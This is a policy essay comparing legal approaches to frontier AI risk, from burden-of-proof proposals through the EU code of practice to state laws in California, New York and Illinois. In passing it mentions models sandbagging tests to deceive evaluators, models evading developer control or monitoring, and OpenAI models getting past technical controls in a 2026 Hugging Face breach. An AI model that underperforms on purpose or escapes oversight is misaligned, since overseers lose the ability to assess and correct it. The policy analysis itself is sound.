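OpenAI's leaders came closer to placing the burden on developers in a proposal at the end of November. They suggested that companies agree on a series of limits to AI capability, and that a developer show it has adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

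### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

Critics raise the serious objection that a law demanding proof nobody can supply bans every frontier model while appearing to license them. A regulator might, for example, set a threshold of a one-in-a-million chance per year of a thousand deaths. To show that a model was below it, a developer would need a reliable estimate of the probability, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found the methods "too nascent for good quantitative analysis". The exemption test in SB 1047's first version would also have amounted to a ban if every release had depended on it. A legislature may decide to ban such models, but it should do so openly.

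A ban also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, every month of delay means more deaths like his, and a regulator that considers only the danger of release will overlook them.

Supporters of the burden can reply that it need not be so strict, since a regulator can ask for more evidence where the possible harm is greater and allow most models to be released with little evidence. OpenAI accepts this much. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open* that obligations should be "proportionate to capabilities and risks", and also wanted the law to make developers demonstrate effective safeguards against models that act outside their instructions. As the case of Opus 4 shows, a developer that cannot prove a model lacks a dangerous capability can treat the model as if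 it has that capability and protect against the consequences.

Showing that safeguards work is easier than listing a model's abilities, though it is also hard, since failing to break a filter does not prove that nobody can. Engineers designed the filter, know what it should stop and can repair it when it fails. They can also use several safeguards in sequence. If three each stop 90% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three. A safety case would also have to defend the assumption that the failures are unrelated, which may well be false, since a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past a filter built from a similar model.

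Meeting the burden this way takes computing power and time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. Anthropic's Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading companies are only months apart. Still, both companies have kept releasing models, so a burden of roughly this weight does not amount to a ban. But they have been judging their own evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers. An outside regulator might be harder to satisfy.

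The reply is weaker for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

Some people also doubt that safeguards will be enough for much more capable systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models in practice, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks of AI very small. If Mowshowitz is right, the developer of a much more capable system might be unable either to prove that it is harmless or to contain it. The developer would then have to stop the project under the burden of proof, and supporters of that burden would say this is the right outcome.

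## The view that law should require the best available process

A developer may be unable to show that its model is safe, however hard it works. Supporters of a duty of means therefore think the law should require the best available testing and risk assessment rather than proof of safety.

The main argument for this approach is that it holds companies responsible only for ignorance they could have avoided. A company would be in breach if it gave its testers two days and a small computing budget, but not if it tried every known method and found nothing, even if someone found the ability a year later. Regulators can also check compliance using records of methods, budgets and working hours, whereas there are no records of an ability that nobody has found.

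The duty also becomes stricter as testing methods improve, without new legislation. If in March researchers publish a better way to draw out a model's hacking skills, a company that tests a model in June has to use it.

Under a law that requires the best available process, a company can comply fully and still release a model that helps someone carry out an attack. The regulator will have no breach to punish, and the people harmed will bear the loss. The approach also depends on how good the best available methods are, and on whether the law changes how companies test or only makes them write more about their tests.

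### Article 55 and the code of practice

The European Union has tried the most detailed version of this approach. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

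The article is only a few lines long and doesn't specify which protocols count or how much testing is enough. The code of practice fills in these details. Three drafts and a final version appeared between November 2024 and July 2025, and each of the first two drafts received more than 300 responses.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers "can rely on" the safety chapter to comply with the Act. However, the preamble to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described adherence as less than "conclusive evidence of compliance". So a signatory that follows the code has a strong case that it complies, but the regulator could still find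 otherwise.

### Three duties in four versions

With each new version of the code, the drafters rewrote the duties that depend most on unavailable knowledge. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came a month after the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and a third draft followed in March 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the final text that companies signed.

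| Version | Drawing out capabilities | Identifying risks | Allowing for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "fully elicit the capabilities of a model" | "continuously and thoroughly identifying systemic risks" | Test in a system that reveals the model's "maximum potential" to pose systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "appropriately elicit the capabilities, propensities and effects of a model" | Five named risks, with encouragement to look for others | Test in systems like the developer's own planned products, and make licensees test theirs |
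| Third draft, March 2025 | "elicit the upper limit of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities" | Four named risks, plus others the developer can reasonably foresee | Take into account "reasonably foreseeable integrations of the model into an AI system" |
| Final code, July 2025 | "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" | Four named risks, plus any that a set process turns up | "match the expected use context" |

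### Drawing out capabilities

The second draft replaced "fully" with "appropriately". A company's elicitation would meet the state-of-the-art standard if it matched "the best-known combination of techniques" for that model or comparable ones. The company had to consider its own methods and any that outsiders had documented well enough for others to reproduce. A company can meet this standard because it needs to know which methods exist, rather than everything its model can do.

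For the most severe risks, companies would also have roughly matched the elicitation effort they put into their leading research projects outside safety. The drafters set targets for the engineering hours spent on elicitation, which should average 75% of those for the company's largest non-safety project where the risk was in the highest tier, and 33% where it was lower. A company that spent 8,000 hours getting the best performance out of a model for a coding product would spend about 6,000 finding out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The wording left some doubt about whether to compare these hours with the other project's elicitation hours or with all of its hours.

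The targets had the advantage of being based on a company's own commercial effort. A company can hardly argue that thorough elicitation is too expensive if it already does this work for a product. But hours are a poor measure of skill, and a company could lower its target by splitting its largest project in two.

The drafters dropped both targets in March 2025. They explained in the third draft that counting hours seemed "inappropriate for the size and organisational structure" of many developers and "would not be sufficient either". They removed other indicators, including a target of 10% of research hours for exploratory safety research, as "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without serving its purpose. According to the drafting plan at the front of the third draft, readers should not expect any such indicators in the final code.

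In another respect, the third draft moved back towards requiring the impossible. Companies would have had to elicit "the upper limit" of a model's capabilities, including some that were only "reasonably foreseeable". Tests give only a lower bound on capabilities, so no developer could know that it had reached the upper limit. The drafters softened this requirement by making the level of elicitation proportionate to the risk. They also pointed out that some people who might misuse a model would not be able to elicit its full capabilities either.

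The final text omits the upper limit. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories use "at least state-of-the-art techniques", which must minimise both the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by doing badly on purpose. The reference to the state of the art supplies a stopping point, which "minimise" alone lacks because another week of work would nearly always reduce the risk a little more.

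At a minimum, the appendix requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are studying, and to test the model with the kinds of tools and software they expect people to use with it.

The comparison with misusers makes the task much more practical. Testers need to determine only what a particular kind of attacker could get out of the model, rather than what the best possible user could. For protection against theft and hacking, the code describes one such attacker as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Testers could use a description like that to work out how much prompting, fine-tuning and computing power the group could manage, and then use the same amount in their tests.

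But the appendix on elicitation does not specify how capable the imagined attackers should be, so each company decides for itself. Matching one group's resources is also not enough for a popular model, because thousands of groups may try to misuse it and one of them may succeed where the testers failed.

Appendix 3.4 deals more directly with companies that put too little effort into evaluation. Evaluation teams need relevant expertise, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. They also need engineers to check whether a software fault or a refusal by the model has lowered its score. For most risks and methods, the code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period, the closest thing to a numerical benchmark of effort remaining in the code. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the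 model too. If a company searches early and cannot find qualified ones, it may go ahead without them but must count their absence as an extra source of uncertainty.

Weaker models can avoid some of these requirements. If a model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on the relevant benchmarks, and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. The original version of SB 1047 had a similar exemption for models weaker than one already known to be safe, but developers had to claim it before training. Under the code, the company compares models it can test.

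### Identifying risks

The first draft committed signatories to identify systemic risks "continuously and thoroughly", with no clear point at which they would be finished, although a sub-measure had them start from the drafters' own list and made identifying further risks optional. In the final code, signatories still commit to "identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model", which sounds like all of them. But Measure 2.1 defines these risks mainly as the ones a company identifies by following a process.

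In this process, the company lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must consider what it knows about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. The code is worded as a duty to achieve a result, but it defines that result by the steps that lead to it, so a company that follows them properly has identified "the systemic risks" in the code's sense even if it has overlooked one.

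This alone would demand too little of a company that failed to imagine many risks, so the code also names four that every signatory must analyse whatever the process turns up: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so companies have to search for unknown risks but don't have to find them all.

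The final code also requires less precision about probability. The first draft would have required developers to work out the probability of harm through each pathway. Under Measure 3.4 of the final text, they must still estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use words such as "unlikely" or "moderate". Developers therefore don't have to invent numbers that no data support. Their estimates are also harder to prove wrong, because an "unlikely" event can happen without showing that anyone misjudged it.

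### Uses that the developer cannot see

A test that revealed a model's "maximum potential" for systemic risk would have to include the most dangerous system anyone could build around it. The second draft would instead have used contracts to cover other companies' products. A developer that only licensed its model would have had to enforce terms requiring each licensee to test the model in a realistic version of the licensee's product, to the developer's standard of rigour. One of the draft's indicators had a target of half of all licensees reporting useful evidence about the most serious risks.

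This might work for a developer with twenty large business customers. It would be nearly unworkable for a model that anyone can download, because the developer may never find out who the licensees are. The third draft made the licensing terms optional. Developers that lacked needed information about other companies' products would instead have used "best efforts" to get it from those companies.

The final code requires evaluations to reflect the products that the company plans or is considering for the model. They must also reflect products that people already build with similar models, if the company knows of them and "cannot exclude a similar use". For example, a company that knows people let a rival's model control their web browsers must test its own model with control of a browser, unless it can rule out that use.

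A duty that depends on what a company knows gives the company a reason not to find out. Other parts of the code limit this incentive. Signatories must gather information relevant to each risk, and the code suggests methods such as market analysis. After release they must monitor the model, and the suggested methods include collecting user feedback and looking for signs of the model in software repositories, public forums and known malware. A company that chooses not to look may therefore avoid a testing duty but breach a monitoring duty. Monitoring will still miss a good deal, because the Act's information-sharing rules mainly require developers to inform the companies that build on their models, rather than requiring those companies to report back.

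### What happens to the remaining ignorance

Even a company that follows these steps perfectly will not fully understand its model. The most useful parts of the final code cover what the company does next.

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. They define levels of risk, mainly in terms of measurable capabilities, and decide in advance how they will use those levels to make that judgment. When they compare a model with the levels, the margin has to allow for tests that fail to elicit the model's full capabilities, for improvements after the assessment, for the past accuracy of similar assessments, and for the chance that someone will get around the safeguards.

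Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 38%. The company finds that better methods developed after release raised its earlier models' scores by up to 15 percentage points. With a similar gain, the new model might reach 53%, so the company should apply the stronger safeguards.

Past results are an imperfect guide here, because the 15 points are the difference between older and newer tests, and the newer tests may also have missed something. The company can estimate how much it missed only from what it later discovered.

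The drafters never set a number for the margin. The second draft required it to be "considerable", and the third required it to be "sufficiently wide", with best efforts to quantify it where possible. The final code requires it to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". A company that wants to release a model has a reason to judge a small margin appropriate, and an official who disagrees cannot cite a figure from the code.

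Under Measure 7.2, signatories must explain in a report to the AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable, with details of their margins and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification "would no longer hold". The report resembles a safety case. Signatories must update it if one of these conditions comes about, if a serious incident occurs, or if testing methods improve enough to undermine the original assessment. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months. The duty therefore covers some facts that did not exist when a signatory first tested its model.

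Measure 7.3 requires companies to explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products. They must also describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and what resources their testers had, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

These details help an official tell a careful company from a careless one when both report finding nothing dangerous. One may have spent 25 days on fine-tuning and tool use, while the other asked the model 200 questions in an afternoon. The samples may also show that the model failed because its tools kept crashing or because it refused the task. The samples are a small part of a large set of tests, so the AI Office can ask for more.

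### Where the code still comes close to a duty of result

The phrase "fully elicited" still appears in Measure 7.3, which requires companies to compare the risks when their safeguards are in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited (pursuant to Appendix 3.2)". Read alone, this requirement would bring back the impossible demand of the first draft.

The word "fully" probably does not require exhaustive testing, because the reference to Appendix 3.2 suggests that a model is fully elicited once the company has done what the appendix requires. The glossary supports this reading. It defines model elicitation as work that helps to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", and "likely" excludes the remote possibilities that no tester could exhaust. But a reader who wanted a stricter meaning could cite one of the code's recitals, which calls for an interpretation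 that serves the purpose of assessing and reducing risk. The drafters could have avoided the argument by deleting "fully".

The more important rule is Measure 4.2, which allows signatories to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, they must first take appropriate measures to ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". Even careful testing does not satisfy this rule if the results are unfavourable or too uncertain. Here the code goes beyond a duty of means and comes close to the view that a developer who cannot show that a model is safe should not release it.

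The rule is still milder than that view in two respects. The company chooses and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the rule requires a reasoned decision but doesn't set a level of safety. The company also doesn't need permission or a reply from the AI Office before releasing the model. It must submit its report by the time of release, though it can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later.

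It is less clear whether a company breaches the rule when it makes a careful decision that turns out to be wrong. "Determined to be acceptable" suggests that an honest and well-founded decision is enough. But "are and will remain acceptable" describes the risks themselves, now and in the future, and nobody can be certain of that. The first reading is more sensible, because a company that could guarantee the risks would remain acceptable would not need the safety margin or the list of failure conditions.

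### Who decides what is state of the art

A duty to use the best methods is unclear unless "best" is clearly defined, and the drafters changed their definition twice. The second draft defined an evaluation method as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators of what a model can do. It excluded benchmarks on which models already score close to the maximum. This standard is hard to apply because nobody polls these researchers, and many of them cannot see the methods companies use internally.

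The third draft relied on "relevant industry consensus" or on confirmation by the AI Office. Industry consensus is easier to establish, but it lets the regulated companies control the standard. The chairs of the groups that drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. If all of those companies neglected an expensive method, they would still meet a standard based on consensus.

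The final glossary closes this gap by defining the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as best. So a company cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. The recitals allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, which makes sense for a model that fails even the easy tasks.

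If the forefront includes better methods that a company's rivals may have but have never published, this definition requires the company to use something it cannot know about, which is a small version of the original problem. The second draft avoided this by counting only a company's own methods and those that outsiders had documented, and a fair regulator would presumably read the final code the same way. The third draft also had larger companies share their testing tools and best practices where this was necessary to deal with systemic risk. In the final version, sharing appears only as an advantage that signatories recognise.

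The glossary does not define "best efforts". In the third draft the phrase covered many things, including forecasts, safety margins and cooperation with licensees. In the final code it applies only to monitoring that helps a company estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. Elsewhere the drafters mostly used "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This makes the code easier to enforce. A company can claim to have tried its best with whatever staff it had, but an outside expert can examine whether a method suits its purpose.

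### Objections from industry and civil society

The most common complaint from companies was that the code demanded too much. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a typical submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to provisions that were "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements" or ahead of what the industry was ready to do. It warned that these provisions would use up limited resources for managing risk without clear benefit.

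The point about resources is serious, since an engineer who spends a week documenting a test can't spend it running another. The drafters partly accepted it. They removed the numerical indicators, let companies reuse earlier assessments that were still appropriate, and allowed for the shortage of qualified outside evaluators. The complaint about going beyond the Act is weaker, because Article 55 is so brief that any usable guidance has to add detail, and a company that dislikes the detail can show compliance in another way.

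Civil society groups worried more about what the drafters had left out. The drafters had cut the list of risks that every signatory must address from six to five and then to four, removing large-scale discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the Act expressly includes fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, and that its recitals mention discrimination and privacy. The drafters had already said that they considered such risks serious but better dealt with under other laws, such as the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms.

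This objection has little to do with knowledge that developers cannot obtain. Researchers have studied discrimination by AI systems for years, and a company can test for it more easily than for loss of control. A short list of risks makes a duty easier to meet, but the drafters did not shorten the list by removing the risks that are hardest to assess. The final code partly addresses the criticism by requiring companies to draw on examples that include discrimination and privacy when they compile their own list of possible risks, although they may then conclude that these are not systemic.

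Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* criticised the same draft from the perspective of open development. The company welcomed much of the work on systemic risk, but objected that the drafters had entrenched two of the "most problematic categories" of systemic risk while weakening transparency, to the disadvantage of smaller organisations. Lawmakers therefore have reason to be careful about which risks they require developers to address, since work on speculative risks takes a small developer's time away from risks its users already face.

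The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supported duties on models. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses them. The comparison supports regulating models and not only their uses, since a fault in a model can spread to thousands of products. But AI testing has no equivalent of the test bench on which an engineer can run an engine at full power and measure it, because nobody knows how to run a model at its full ability.

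### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's list of signatories to the code at the start of August 2025 included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Meta refused to sign. The fact that most leading developers signed is some evidence against the claim that the final duties are impossible, because their lawyers had every reason to look for commitments the companies could not keep. It is weaker evidence that the duties are demanding, since a company may sign because it already does most of what the code requires, or because it expects a regulator to be lenient about the rest.

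Outsiders can check part of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation practices of eight developers with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, included Meta and three Chinese companies as well as firms that had agreed to sign. It checked, for example, whether testers had relaxed the limits on how much text a model could process in hacking tests, and whether they had given the model five attempts at a task. A duty to elicit "fully" would not allow such a comparison, because every developer would fail it.

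The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, as the *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Article 101 of the Act also allows it to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

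Even if a court decided that Article 55 of the Act required risks to be acceptable in fact, the Commission would have to show fault before imposing a fine. This requirement is important for a developer that has tried hard and missed something, and it answers much of the objection to punishing companies for not knowing what they could not have known. A recall does not depend on fault in the same way, which is reasonable because a model can be dangerous even if nobody was careless.

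Enforcement will depend heavily on expertise, because officials who check compliance with this code have to judge whether a company's methods were at the forefront of a field that changes every few months. To enforce a duty of result, they would instead need to establish what happened. In their statement on the final code, the chairs and vice-chairs for the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with better pay and faster hiring. They also warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Without staff with this expertise, the AI Office would have to learn the state of the art from the companies it supervises.

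## The view that law should require disclosure and kept promises

Supporters of disclosure laws want developers to publish their own safety frameworks, which are written plans for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. They also want developers to follow those frameworks, report serious incidents and not mislead anyone about the risks. They rely on the fact that an official can check whether a company kept a promise without knowing which testing methods are best.

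A developer can meet disclosure duties and keep its promises while knowing very little about what its model can do, because it knows which plan it wrote, which tests it ran and what the results were. If it hasn't discovered that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, it has no such finding to disclose. The duties still have some force, since a company that promises a test and then skips it has broken the law even if the model is harmless.

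Legislators lack knowledge too, and disclosure may help them decide whether stricter rules are necessary by showing them what companies plan and what goes wrong. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called California's SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026.

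### SB 53's framework and transparency report

The statute, which the AI legislation database AGORA lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company can look up both numbers. When the state's Department of Technology recommends its annual updates to these definitions, it must consider whether a company could work out before training that the law would cover it.

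A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

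None of this requires the developer to know everything its model can do. The statute requires the developer to set thresholds but lets it choose their level. It also requires the developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but does not require it to hire any.

When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. For smaller frontier developers, this contains little more than a release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Developers list only the uses they intend, so they don't have to predict how others will use the model. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also send summaries, normally every three months, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, covering any assessment of the risks from its internal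 use of models.

The disclosures required by SB 53 summarize work the company has done, so a company that did little can comply with a short report. The state doesn't receive the raw test outputs that the EU code requires. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists testing disclosure and the annual outside audits in SB 1047 among the requirements that the drafters left out of the new law.

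### What counts as a foreseeable risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step would generally fall outside this definition, however much damage it did.

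In SB 53, the word "foreseeable" comes closest to requiring knowledge a developer may lack. The statute does not specify who must be able to foresee the risk, but in negligence cases courts usually consider what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen. A developer whose framework ignored biological weapons would therefore have a weak defence if it said that nobody at the company had thought of them. But no clause penalises a developer for failing to plan for a risk that nobody could have foreseen.

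The word "foreseeable" has an odder effect on incident reports. Among other incidents, developers must report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model acting alone disrupts hospital equipment in a way that no expert had imagined, and 60 people die. The company could argue that the risk was not foreseeable and therefore not a "catastrophic risk". It would probably have to report the deaths anyway, because developers must also report loss of control that causes death. Still, regulators have most to learn from disasters that nobody foresaw, and the drafters could have left "foreseeable" out of the reporting duty.

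### False statements and the good-faith exception

No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to documents the law requires.

On its own, this rule would put even a careful company at risk. Suppose a developer tested a model for two months and then wrote that the model could not help with biological weapons. If someone later got the model to help, the developer's statement would have been false. SB 53 therefore exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

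The exception covers a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. If the law required only good faith, the exception would protect a company that barely tested its model but sincerely believed it was safe. Because the statement must also be reasonable, the company needs some basis for it, and a court can look at how the company tested. A company that is honestly unaware of a problem is therefore much better protected if it searched properly.

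The company can also avoid the problem by claiming less. "We tested this model for one afternoon and found nothing" is true and not misleading. SB 53 doesn't forbid such brief testing unless the company's own framework promises more. Supporters would answer that without the disclosure, readers might not have known how little testing the company did.

### Incident reports, penalties and whistleblowers

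Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company cannot miss it for an incident it has not found, but a company that watches its models less closely will also have fewer incidents to report. The company's framework must describe how it identifies incidents, and the company must do what it described. Members of the public can also report incidents.

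Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in this group, although several violations could add up. SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53, but its penalty clause sets no fine for breaching them.

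The whistleblower rules may do more than the fines, because employees can often tell what a company left out of a report, while officials reading it cannot. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. They may report this to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously inside the company.

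### How New York gave up its bar on release

New York's legislature passed a more demanding law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The act prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place to prevent such a risk.

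The bar on release, like the similar clause in the final SB 1047, did not mention what the developer knew, so even a careful developer could have breached it. The bill was more lenient about harm inflicted by another person, which counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

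Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what an unreasonable risk was. This is partly right, because the bill did not define the term and the attorney general would have chosen whom to sue. But the attorney general would have had to bring a civil action, so a court would have made the final decision.

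Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after reaching an agreement with legislators to change it. She complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

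Amendments to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the June text with one very close to SB 53. The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Subject | Text passed in June 2025 | Text in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Prohibits release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Sets no limit on risk |
| Safety plan | Must contain reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects, and the developer must comply with it |
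| Tests | Developer keeps records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments |
| False statements | Prohibits "knowingly" false or misleading statements about required documents | Prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception |
| Incident reports | Cover serious failures of controls if they show increased risk | Mostly cover deaths, injuries and very large damage |
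| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The loss of the bar on release received most of the attention, but the loss of the test records may matter as much to a regulator trying to tell careful companies from careless ones. Any developer can record its tests, even if they miss something, and an expert who can repeat them can see how thoroughly the company looked. The June text also required the safety plan to explain how the developer would test whether people could misuse or modify the model, combine it with other software or run it with more computing power. This covered much of what elicitation involves, and it was also achievable because the developer only had to describe its procedure. Hochul's complaint about specificity was a good reason to rewrite the bar on release, but not to drop these duties, which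 were among the more specific in the bill.

The narrower incident reporting requirement is another loss. OpenAI's models got past technical controls when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the June text would probably have required OpenAI to report this within 72 hours if it had been in force. Under the definition New York took from California, an incident in which nobody is hurt usually counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face incident met these conditions.

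New York gained some things in return. The developer must now comply with its framework as well as publish it, and must send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. The June text banned only knowingly false statements, but the ban now also covers false statements made with unreasonable carelessness about the truth. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so it cannot wait until it is certain. California's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, which leaves more room for delay.

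The New York State Senate's amended text also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the system, and the large developers pay its costs. The office can make rules and consider requiring more reporting. It could probably use these powers to require more informative frameworks, but the Act gives it no clear power to require stronger safeguards. The Act has no whistleblower section like California's.

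### What Illinois's auditors will check

California and New York rely on officials, employees and outsiders to notice when a company has broken its promises, while Illinois will require a check every year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI. The law's sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

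Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53, including the framework's ten subjects and the good-faith exception. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must also hire an outside auditor each year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. It can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

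The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which deals with frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in the report, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out its plan.

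So the auditor mainly judges whether the company followed its framework, and the Act does not require an opinion on whether the framework is good. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in 80% of its trials on a set of weapons-related tasks. A new model succeeds in 60%, and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. The auditor can check that the company ran the trials and counted correctly. The report does not have to address whether the threshold should have been 30%.

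The ban on misleading statements may still require auditors to consider some questions of quality. Because the ban is in the same section, the auditor must consider whether the company's published claims about risk were false and, if so, whether they were reasonable. An auditor can hardly judge a claim such as "this model poses no serious biological risk" without examining how the company tested the model. However, caution might lead auditors to avoid the subject or companies to avoid making such claims.

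Audits also work better on precise promises. If a framework commits the company to 1,000 hours of attacks on its safeguards by outside experts, the auditor can count the hours. The auditor can confirm little about a promise of "appropriate" testing beyond the fact that someone considered what testing was appropriate.

### State laws and Congress

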